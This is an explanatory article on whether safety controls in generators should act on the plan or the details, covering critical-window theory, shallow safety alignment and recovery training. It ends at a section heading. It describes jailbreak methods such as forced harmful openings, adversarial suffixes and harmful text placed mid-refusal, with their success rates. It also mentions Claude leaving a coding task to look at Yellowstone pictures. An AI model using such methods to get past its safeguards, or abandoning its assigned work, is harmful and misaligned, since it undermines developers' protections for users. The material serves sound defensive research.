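# Should safety controls target a generator's plan or its details?

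## What do "plan" and "detail" mean in a generator, and where can a safety control act?

Generative models, or generators, are computer programs that learn from examples to produce something new, such as a paragraph, a picture or the movements of a robot arm. Some of their output is harmful, so developers add safety controls, meaning anything that makes the output safer by training, steering, filtering or stopping the generator.

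Most generators build an output in many small steps. Some steps settle what kind of thing the output will be, and others fill in the details. A developer who adds a safety control has to pick which steps it acts on. That choice affects how much harm the control removes, how much harmless output it spoils, and how easily an attacker can get around it.

An output's *plan* is the set of choices that constrain the rest of it, such as an intent, a layout or a subgoal. Its *details* are the choices that fill in the output without changing the plan, such as wording, texture or a single motor command. The distinction is a matter of degree, since almost every choice rules something out.

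### Three kinds of generator

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary given the prompt and the text so far, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, without revising earlier tokens. The plan includes whether to answer the request and what the answer will recommend, while the choice between "big" and "large" is usually a detail.

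A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, or working notes, before its final answer, which puts at least part of its plan into readable text. Without a trace, any plan has to be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found small plans of this kind in Qwen-3 models. They gave the models the words "Someone who handles financial records is" and looked for internal features that represented the coming noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared and pushed the model towards "an" over "a". When the researchers switched such features off, the models got "an" wrong more often. On rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

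Finding a plan in the activations does not prove that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme of a couplet from the activations at the line break. The classifiers worked well in the largest model of each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but in every other model tested, the swap had almost no effect. A control that reads activations could therefore detect a "plan" that does not influence the text.

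An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each denoising step until a picture remains. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) explains statistically why large shapes come first. The power of a natural image at spatial frequency $\omega$ falls off roughly as $P(\omega) \propto \omega^{-\beta}$, so gradual changes across the picture (low frequencies) are stronger than rapid ones (high frequencies). Standard noise has equal power at all frequencies, so adding it to a training image obscures the weaker high frequencies first. Generation reverses this process, so the low frequencies emerge first.

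Those low frequencies determine shape, layout and large-scale colour, while the high ones carry texture and edges, according to *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). For images, then, the plan is roughly the low-frequency content and the details are the rest. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes these high-frequency details as highly constrained by the shapes already in place.

Many recent robots divide the work between two models. A planner, usually a language model that also accepts images, generates a subgoal from an image of the scene. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example "pick up the plate". A vision-language-action model then carries out the subgoal by mapping camera images and an instruction to robot commands. *τ0-VLA* (2026) calls these the high level, which determines the appropriate subtask, and the low level, which determines how to execute it.

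*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single loop to describe such systems. The planner reads the task and the latest observations and issues an instruction. The controller keeps producing actions under that instruction until a termination condition returns control to the planner. The condition can be a timer or a detector that reports when the robot has reached the subgoal. For a timer, the paper recommends 4 to 8 seconds, because longer gaps hurt multi-step tasks and shorter ones take more computation. The controller runs far faster. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's 2026 account of its humanoid robot, a slow layer sets goals, a faster one produces joint targets 200 times a second, and a bottom layer sends actuator commands 1,000 times a second. At 200 joint targets a second, a subgoal lasting 4 to 8 seconds would cover 800 to 1,600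 of them.

### Abstract or concrete, early or late

In image diffusion, it is reasonable to treat the plan as the abstract part of the output and to assume that this part comes first, since layout is more abstract than texture and the model fixes it earlier. In other generators, the most abstract features are not always fixed first.

Although a single token is a small, concrete choice, the first one in a language model's reply can show whether the model is refusing. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, all 300 recorded refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". *SDialog* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3 8B, where "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token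 was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing.

These counts show that the opening predicts the outcome, but not whether it causes the outcome or whether the activations had already determined it before the first token. In an ordinary language model, the first token generated is also the first on the page, so it is also hard to tell whether an effect comes from the token's order in time or its position in the text.

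Diffusion language models separate the order in which text is generated from its position. They start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each denoising step, anywhere in the text. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this to test order and position independently. They wrote a short refusal into the blank reply before the first step and varied its position. In models without safety training, the refusal reduced harmful answers most when it was at the front, but it still reduced them when it was three-quarters of the way through the reply. A phrase near the end of a reply can therefore act as part of the plan if the generator fixes it early enough.

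A generator can also make plan choices late. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, cite a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude switched from a coding task to looking at pictures of Yellowstone partway through. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens in GPT-3.5's output, some of them spaces, where choosing a different token led to a very different continuation. A robot's planner routinely issues a new subgoal every few seconds, after thousands of motor commands have already gone out.

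A generator also doesn't have to go from abstract to concrete. Li and colleagues prove this with a toy construction in which the output is made of several separate fields. For any chosen order of the fields, a process that hides them one by one in reverse defines a generator that settles them in the chosen order. So one could build a generator that fixes the colour of a hat before it fixes whether anyone is wearing it. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* similarly proposes a different kind of noise for images, under which the model would no longer work through the frequencies in sequence. Finding the order therefore requires measuring the particular generator, including its critical windows, the short runs of steps in which one feature goes from undecided to settled.

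### What a control can do at each level

Controls differ in what they change and when they act. Training alters the model before anyone uses it. Steering shifts the model's activations or next-token probabilities while it runs, without changing the trained model itself. A filter inspects the prompt, the activations, a subgoal or the finished output, and blocks or replaces it. Stopping ends a generation partway through. All four can act on either the plan or the details.

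| Control | On the plan | On the details |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach a model to refuse a class of requests | Teach a model to avoid slurs, or a robot to move slowly near people |
| Steering | Shift activations towards refusal before the reply starts; alter the early denoising steps | Lower the probability of particular words; alter the late denoising steps |
| Filtering | Check a reasoning trace or a subgoal | Check finished text or a finished image; correct a motor command |
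| Stopping | Reject a subgoal before the robot moves | Halt a reply in mid-sentence, or an arm in mid-swing |

A filter on the prompt acts before any plan exists, so it has to predict what the generator would do with the request. Howard and colleagues describe Constitutional Classifiers, which act on the output instead. They score a partial reply at every token and can halt it.

Each kind of control has its own weakness. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, observe that training gives only statistical assurance, because its examples sparsely cover a practically unlimited range of conversations. Steering can distort meaning or style. External filters detect only the categories their makers included.

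Speed also constrains safety controls in robots. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with two loops. A slow monitor reasons about the meaning of the scene about once a second, and a fast filter corrects commands about 100 times a second. The filter can use, for instance, a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and limits commands so that the robot stays in them.

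### Measuring a control

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that still produce harmful output. It is not very informative on its own, because a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Collateral damage is the loss of quality or helpfulness that a control causes in harmless output, such as a wrong answer, a smeared portrait or a robot that stops short of the table.

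Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and that test results carry over to real traffic. Control A has an attack success rate of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 20%, while control B has rates of 10% and 3%. By attack success rate alone, A is twice as good. A lets through 5 harmful answers and B lets through 10, but A refuses 1,980 harmless requests and B refuses only 297. Most operators would probably pick B. But suppose B also degrades the answers it allows, reducing the share that are correct from 80% to 60%. Then about 1,900 more harmless requests get a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is as bad as a refusal, B now harms honest users slightly more than A does.

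Real trade-offs can be just as steep. *TRACE* (2026) tested a defence against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, on Llama-3.1-8B. Increasing the defence's strength reduced the mean success rate of those attacks from 31.32% to 23.63%, but raised refusals of safe prompts from 12.15% to 47.52%, compared with 5.48% for the original model. One possible explanation, from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), is that a model often suppresses more harm by learning to refuse a broader range of requests, including harmless ones that share surface wording with harmful ones.

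Measured over-refusal depends a good deal on which harmless prompts are tested. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused under 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions on average. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points over the undefended model. Definitions of over-refusal also vary. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals of safe prompts as well as full ones.

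Attack success rates are also hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons are between different kinds of quantity. This can happen when the number of attempts per prompt differs. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refuse when they always pick the most likely token, and sampled replies with much more random token choice. Depending on the model, between 2% and 16% of the replies were no longer coherent refusals. With ten replies per prompt, between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts had at least one coherent reply that did not refuse.

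Protection can increase without increasing collateral damage. Howard and colleagues built a control that first generates the opening of the model's most likely reply. If the opening reads as a refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards the opening and generates normally from the original prompt. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models would not have refused went through ordinary generation unchanged. However, this control only preserves refusals that the model would already have made, so it doesn't help when the model's most likely reply is harmful.

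### The case for each level

A control that acts on the plan can stop harm before it begins. A reply that opens with a refusal and keeps to it contains no half-written instructions, and a robot that rejects "put the metal bowl in the microwave" never makes any of the movements involved. The control also has much less to check, since it examines one subgoal instead of a thousand or so joint targets. Purpose is also easier to see in the plan. Li, Yin and colleagues call the fast filters on motor commands semantically blind. Such a filter can prevent a collision, but it may not distinguish pouring water into a glass from pouring it over a power strip, because both motions can be collision-free.

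The argument for controlling details is that they directly affect the world. "Put the knife in the drawer" is a harmless subgoal, but the path of the blade determines whether anyone gets hurt. Approving an instruction also gives little protection if the controller follows instructions badly. Hu and colleagues found that a controller with extra training in simulation performed worst of those they compared, probably because the training had weakened its instruction-following. Sometimes there is no readable plan to approve. The top layer of Figure's robot passes its goals down as internal numerical codes, which a text filter couldn't inspect. A system that generates text or images can check the finished output before anyone sees it. But Li, Yin and colleagues point out that no content filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool afterwards, which makes the command to the motors the last point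 at which a control can act.

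## When does a generator commit to what it will produce?

One way to find out when a generator committed to something is to erase part of a finished output and have the same generator fill it in again. If we delete the last sentence of a language model's story about a cat, the new ending will almost certainly still be about a cat, but if we keep only the first three words, the new story could be about a dog. The model committed to a cat somewhere between those two cuts. The equivalent for an image model is to add noise to a finished picture and denoise it again.

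Li and colleagues call this a forward-reverse experiment, and in *Blink of an eye* they use it to build a theory of commitment that covers both language models and diffusion models. The forward half erases output, and the reverse half generates as usual from whatever is left. The theory requires the erasing to happen in stages, each depending only on the stage before it. Deleting tokens from right to left meets this condition, and so does adding Gaussian noise.

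Let $t$ measure how much of the output has been lost to deleted tokens or added noise, with $t = 0$ for a finished output. Generation reverses this process, so a large $t$ corresponds to an early point in generation.

### The theorem

The theory treats everything a generator might produce for one prompt as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful replies. A small group $A$ can sit inside a larger group $B$, as stories about ginger cats sit inside stories about cats. If we erase part of a ginger-cat story and regenerate it, then for some values of $t$ the result will be a typical cat story, in which the cat can be any colour. At those values, the generator has committed to a cat but not to its colour.

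To define "typical", Li and colleagues use the total variation distance between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event.

Write $p_t^A$ for the distribution of what remains of outputs from group $A$ after erasing an amount $t$, and "rest" for all outputs outside $B$. For a chosen error $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, two times matter:

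- $T_{\text{end}}$ is the smallest $t$ at which $\mathrm{TV}(p_t^A, p_t^B) \le \epsilon$. From here up, too little remains to distinguish ginger cats from cats in general.
- $T_{\text{start}}$ is the largest $t$ at which $\mathrm{TV}(p_t^B, p_t^{\text{rest}}) \ge 1-\epsilon^2$. From here down, enough remains to distinguish cats from everything else.

The theorem covers every $t$ between $T_{\text{end}}$ and $T_{\text{start}}$. If one erases that much of an output from $A$ and regenerates it, the distribution of results is within

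$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

of group $B$ in total variation. Here $W$ is the share of outputs outside $B$ divided by the share inside it.

The proof has two steps. The first compares regenerating from the remains of $A$ with regenerating from the remains of $B$. Those remains differ by at most $\epsilon$, and running the same generator on both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the results also differ by at most $\epsilon$. The second step compares regenerating from the remains of $B$ with $B$ itself. These would match exactly if the generator always stayed inside $B$, so the only error comes from the chance that it leaves. This chance is small, by Bayes' rule, when the remains of $B$ and of the rest hardly overlap. The bound on this chance involves a square root, which is why $T_{\text{start}}$ is defined with $\epsilon^2$.

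If half of all outputs are in $B$, then $W=1$, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 guarantees a distance of at most 0.17. If only 1 in 100 is in $B$, then $W=99$, and the same $\epsilon$ gives a bound of about 7, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. Harmful replies from a well-trained model are usually rare, so the theorem can give a useful bound for them only with a much smaller $\epsilon$, which means a stricter test of whether the groups are separate.

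A critical window is the part of generation when the output narrows from $B$ to $A$. It opens at $T_{\text{before}}$, the smallest $t$ at which $A$ is indistinguishable from $B$ while $B$ is still distinct from the rest. It closes at $T_{\text{after}}$, the largest $t$ at which $A$ is distinct from everything else.

*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) presented an earlier version of the theory that covered only Gaussian diffusion. It assumed that the data came from groups that each had a single smooth peak, and its error bound could grow with the number of dimensions. The newer proof drops both restrictions.

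### How wide is a window?

The simplest example has two equally common groups, each a bell-shaped cloud with variance 1, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Adding noise for a time $t$ moves the centres in to $e^{-t}\mu$ and $-e^{-t}\mu$ while the variance stays at 1. Li and colleagues' formulas for the window are

$$T_{\text{before}}=\ln\|\mu\|+\ln 2+\ln\frac1\epsilon,\qquad T_{\text{after}}=\ln\|\mu\|-\ln\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

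With $\epsilon=0.1$, the window opens at $\ln\|\mu\|+3.00$ and closes at $\ln\|\mu\|-1.36$, so it is about 4.4 time units wide. This width doesn't depend on the distance between the groups or the number of dimensions. Moving the groups apart makes the generator commit earlier, but not more gradually. If $\|\mu\|$ is 100, for instance, the window runs from 7.6 down to 3.2.

These formulas are bounds, and the real change is more abrupt. For two such groups, one can directly calculate how often a regenerated output stays in its original group:

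| Noise time $t$ | Distance from each centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations | Regenerated outputs that stay in their group |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln\|\mu\|+3.00$ | 0.05 | 50% |
| $\ln\|\mu\|+0.69$ | 0.5 | 60% |
| $\ln\|\mu\|$ | 1 | 78% |
| $\ln\|\mu\|-0.69$ | 2 | 97% |
| $\ln\|\mu\|-1.36$ | 3.9 | over 99.9% |

The share rises from 60% to 97% in 1.4 time units. Physicists call this transition speciation and had already located its middle. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) gives Biroli and colleagues' formula for the time of that midpoint, $\tfrac12\log\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest variance of the data in any direction. For two distant groups, $\Lambda$ is close to $\|\mu\|^2$, so the formula gives $\ln\|\mu\|$, the middle row of the table.

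The window can be much narrower when a diffusion language model generates text by filling in blanks. Li and colleagues consider a generator with only two possible outputs, which differ in $D$ positions. Filling in any one of those positions determines the output. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $D=10$, the window runs from 99% of the positions blank down to 63%. With $D=100$, it runs from 99.9% down to 95.5%. The more the two outputs differ, the earlier and more suddenly this kind of generator commits to one.

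The window's width also depends on the kind of noise. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies generators whose possible outputs are a large random set of binary strings of length $d$. The window takes up a share of the noise range on the order of $\log(d)/d$ when the noise blanks out positions, and $\sqrt{\log(d)/d}$ when the noise is Gaussian or swaps tokens for random ones. For a string of 10,000 positions, ignoring constant factors, the share is 0.09% with blanking and 3% with the other two. A control that has to act inside the window would therefore need far more precise timing with blanking.

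### Safe and harmful replies

Li and colleagues apply the theory to jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In their model, a reply comes from either a safe mode or a harmful mode. The two modes produce the same text up to some token, then become almost completely different within the next $k$ tokens, which are called the critical window. For a jailbreak, the window is at the start, because a safe reply opens with a refusal. When Claude drifted from coding to pictures of Yellowstone, the window came in the middle of the task, when it decided to search for them.

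Bayes' rule shows why it is hard to return to the safe mode. Suppose the two modes are equally likely at first and a reply has begun "Sure, here is how to". If the harmful mode produces this opening 20% of the time and the safe mode 0.02% of the time, the chance that the rest of the reply will be safe is $0.0002/(0.0002+0.2)$, or about 0.1%.

Developers can improve those odds by fine-tuning a model on replies that start harmfully and are then corrected, so that the safe mode also includes replies with bad openings. If this raises the safe mode's probability of the opening from 0.02% to 2%, the chance of a safe continuation rises to about 9%. Li and colleagues use this to explain why fine-tuning on corrections remedies safety training that affects only the first few tokens.

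The two-mode model is a simplification, and a detector built on it did poorly. Li and colleagues compared how likely a reply was under ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and under a copy fine-tuned not to refuse. A reply that is much more likely under the copy should be harmful. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the detector caught between 3% and 10% of attacks in five categories and none in two others. A small classifier trained on the model's activations caught between 66% and 100%, depending on the category. Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned copy may have been a poor stand-in for the harmful mode.

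Commitment can also build up gradually. In another example, Li and colleagues model solving a maths problem as a random walk, in which each step goes either towards the right answer or towards a wrong one. A strong solver steps the right way with probability $0.5+\Delta$, and a weak solver with probability $0.5-\Delta$. No single step shows which solver is at work, but the count of good and bad steps eventually does. The two are almost fully distinguishable after

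$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\epsilon^2)}{2\Delta^2}$$

steps, provided that the walk cannot reach an answer sooner. The example requires an $\epsilon$ below about 0.016. With $\epsilon=0.015$, a strong solver who is right 60% of the time and a weak one who is right 40% of the time are distinguishable after about 455 steps. At 55% and 45%, it takes about 1,800. The total length of the solution makes no difference. If harm builds up this way, as a slight lean in many individually harmless steps, there is no decisive token for a control to block.

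### Tests on language models

Li and colleagues first tested the theory in a setting where they could predict the windows exactly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to complete five sentences by choosing one of two words in each, such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship". The theory predicts that the first commitment comes between "1. The" and "1. The P", because the letter P already rules out "Ninja". They cut a completed answer at different points, regenerated the rest and measured how often the new choices matched the originals, using 10,000 generations. The probability of a match jumped at the predicted tokens. This confirms the theory's description of the process, but the test was easy because the prompt had made the choices obvious.

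The second test used reasoning, where nobody knows the windows in advance. Li and colleagues took 400 questions from each of seven maths and reasoning benchmarks and had three models work through them step by step. They then cut each solution at a series of points, regenerated the rest 100 times per cut and checked how often the final answer stayed the same. They counted a critical window wherever that share jumped by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, windows were common, and the solutions that contained them were much less accurate:

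| Model | MATH solutions with a critical window | Accuracy gap compared with solutions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 41 points lower |
| Phi-3-7B | 30.2% | 36 points lower |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.6% | 46 points lower |

The accuracy gap was in the same direction on all seven benchmarks and ranged from 3 points for Qwen on AQuA to 73 points for Llama on ARC Easy.

In one case, Qwen had to count the four-sided shapes formed by joining four of six points, the five corners of a regular pentagon and its centre. The correct answer is 15. Inside the critical window, the model wrote that the centre had to be one of the four points. From then on, it was heading for the wrong answer, 10.

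Part of the accuracy gap probably follows from how Li and colleagues define a window, so the gap is not good evidence that windows cause errors. If a model gets a question right in 80% of fresh attempts, the share of matching answers starts at about 80% and cannot jump by 50 points unless it falls first. An answer that the model rarely gives has to climb from near zero, and on questions that the model can usually solve, the rare answers are the wrong ones. So a window often marks where the model departed from its usual behavior. This is still useful for a safety control, because a harmful reply from a mostly safe model is also such a departure.

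Whether windows occur also depends on how randomly the model picks tokens. There are none if it always picks its most likely token, because the prompt then fixes the whole output, or if it picks tokens completely at random. Li and colleagues tried four settings between these extremes on MATH and found no pattern that held for all three models.

### What the timing means for a control

Before the window opens, a detector can barely distinguish replies that will turn out harmful from those that will turn out safe. Its catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of safe and harmful partial replies. Suppose the safe and harmful modes are equally common and $\epsilon=0.1$. At $T_{\text{before}}$, the harmful mode is within 0.1 of the full mixture, and therefore within 0.2 of the safe mode. A detector that flags 1% of safe partial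 replies can then catch at most 21% of harmful ones. Reading a language model's activations doesn't raise this limit, because the model computes them from the prompt and the text so far, and they contain no information about random choices it has yet to make. A filter can still use the prompt to estimate how likely harm is, but it cannot tell which of the possible replies the model will produce.

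After the window closes, harm can still be detected in principle, but the generator has already committed to what it will produce. Suppose a filter finds harm in the last paragraph of a reply and has the model rewrite that paragraph. If the window was in the first sentence, the rewrite will most likely be harmful too. To get a different outcome from an unchanged model, the system has to delete everything back to a point before the window and generate again.

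The other option is to push the model toward output it would not produce by itself, for instance by steering its activations. The theorem does not cover this because it assumes that the same generator runs throughout. Commitment also need not be visible in the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that Qwen3-4B's preference between two answers settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, and that steering shifted the preference without reliably changing the answer.

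That leaves the window itself as the easiest place to intervene, since the outcome is still open there and a small change can decide it. But the forward-reverse experiment locates the window only after the output is complete, and it takes many regenerations. A developer can use the experiment to choose which steps to train on, as in fine-tuning on corrections. During live use, the control would have to rely on windows being in roughly the same place from one output to the next. This is plausible for refusals, which come at the start of a reply, but much less so for a mistake in the middle of a long solution.

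### Several commitments in a row

Most outputs involve more than one commitment. Li and colleagues describe these commitments as a tree. The root stands for everything the generator could produce, each branching splits a group of possible outputs into smaller groups, and a single generation follows one path from the root to a leaf. The five-sentence test had five windows in a row, one for each blank. Li and Chen also experimented on pictures of cars from the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1. Changing a car's size and background took more noise than changing its colour, which suggests that the model settles colour last.

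The branchings can form a continuum. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) analyses a kind of data in which the first split begins a continuous cascade of finer ones, so no single step separates the plan from the details. The paper measures progress through the cascade by the probability that two random samples from the data are already distinguishable at the current noise level.

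Trees for text can also be much deeper than trees for images. Gaussian noise shrinks all the distances between groups at once, so in Li and colleagues' examples the number of separate levels stays constant or grows very slowly with image size. Deleting tokens removes one choice at a time, so a text can have as many levels as it has tokens. A safety control may therefore need to cover only a few windows for an image but hundreds for a long text.

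The toy generator with separate fields showed that a generator doesn't always settle its plan first, because the order of the branchings depends on the sampler, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into an output. Li and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If two generators reverse the same erasing process and produce nearly the same groups in the same proportions, then nearly the same tree describes both. A developer could therefore look for windows in one image model and expect similar timing in a close copy, but not in a model with a different kind of noise.

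Some samplers settle the plan and the details almost together. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) examines a language model that refines all the positions of its answer at once. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, 86% of positions had their final token after the first pass. The rest settled at an even rate over the remaining passes. A control that started at the second pass would act after most of the plan and most of the details were in place.

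### When the theorem gives no answer

The theorem applies only if $T_{\text{end}}$ is smaller than $T_{\text{start}}$, which is not guaranteed. For example, suppose four equally common groups lie on a line in two pairs, with 200 units between the members of each pair. The theorem can show that a diffusion model chooses the pair before the member only if some noise level hides the difference within a pair but preserves the difference between pairs. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the pairs must be at least about 2,100 units apart, roughly ten times the distance within them. If they are closer, $T_{\text{end}}$ is not smaller than $T_{\text{start}}$ and the theorem gives no bound, though the model may still tend to choose the pair first.

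It is even harder to say when a generator commits to a feature that varies by degree. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which should take less noise to turn into a red or yellow car than into a purple one. Colour then has no single moment of commitment, because the range of possible colours narrows steadily as the noise clears. Many harms also vary by degree, such as how graphic an image is or how much usable detail a set of instructions contains. A developer can set a threshold for harm, but outputs just on either side of it will stay almost indistinguishable until late in the generation.

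## Is it enough to control a language model's opening words?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind compared two chat models with their base models, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training. They found that safety training had changed the models' predictions mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

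They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the safety-trained model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the base model's. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose only two next tokens are possible. If the trained model assigns the first a probability of 95% and the base model assigns it 5%, the divergence is 2.65. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, it is only 0.02.

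Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 requests in a test set called HEx-PHI. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model and the safety-trained model the request and the answer so far, then computed the divergence between their predictions for the next token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher in the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

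A second experiment tested how much the opening matters by itself. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained versions had rates of 0% and 2.1% without the added opening, so controlling the opening is nearly enough for plainly worded requests. But safety training that relies on the opening is fragile, because if a reply gets past its first few words without a refusal, the rest is almost unprotected.

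### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example replies refuse at once, and nobody naturally writes half a set of instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with refusals generates almost no bad openings to learn from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why a model learns little even from the later tokens of a refusal. They use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a language model's tendency to continue a text as it began. By their definition, a base model has this property if, after some position, it always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

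Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability $p$ of each token in an example reply by minimising $-\log p$. The model converts a score for each token into a probability, and training pushes up the score of the example's token by an amount proportional to $1-p$. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 1% as the first word of a reply, the push is 0.99. After "I cannot fulfil your", it might already give "request" 98%, so the push is only 0.02. Most of the learning therefore happens at the words that start the refusal.

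Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. At late positions, the next-token probabilities depend on the model's weights with a sensitivity below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the scores depend on the weights. With $\epsilon=0.01$, that is $0.14C$. One training update therefore barely changes the late predictions, so nearly the same condition holds at the next update and the same argument applies again. The theorem covers ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, if the updates are small enough in total.

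Real models meet the condition only loosely. In two Llama base models, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But with $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is no tighter than one that holds for any model. The theorem therefore describes a plausible tendency and does not prove that these models had to end up shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the training signal weakens along the reply, so the model's preferences at later positions change only partly.

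### Training a model to recover

Both explanations suggest training on text that the base model would not predict. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples from a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and an abrupt refusal $r$. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

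where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a reply. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ and the original model's own replies $y'$, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. In half of the safety examples $k$ was 0, which is a normal refusal. In the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

Researchers tested recovery training with forced openings, in which the tester writes the first tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues. The original model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after 5 forced tokens and in 57.0% after 40. After recovery training, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rate of attacks that work through the prompt fell less. An automated search for adversarial text to append to the request succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older model, fell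 slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Recovery training teaches a model to abandon a harmful answer it has started and refuse, rather than fix the answer's details. This adds later points at which the plan can change. In the two-mode theory, a bad opening therefore becomes weaker evidence that the rest will be harmful.

These extra points cover mainly the situations in which the model has practised. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when harmful text appears in the middle of a refusal instead of at the start of the reply. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and varied the length of the harmful text from 25 to 100 tokens:

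| Training examples | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text mid-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from harm mid-refusal | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The copy trained on bad starts did much better than the one trained on plain refusals, but it was several times as vulnerable in the middle of a reply as the copy trained on mid-refusal harm. On Gemma-2-9B, however, training on mid-refusal harm left the model more vulnerable to bad starts, with attack success rates of 13.8–29.2%, against 7.1–22.6% for training on bad starts. Even after a model has been refusing for many tokens, someone who can change the text can evidently still get it to produce harmful content.

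Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make the practice harder by also interfering with the model's activations. They first compute a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. During fine-tuning, they remove the activations' component along that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, while still training the model to refuse. The model therefore has to learn to refuse even when its usual internal signal is missing. Across four model families and six attacks, they report that attack success fell by about 95%, with minimal loss of capability.

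### Making harmful text less likely throughout

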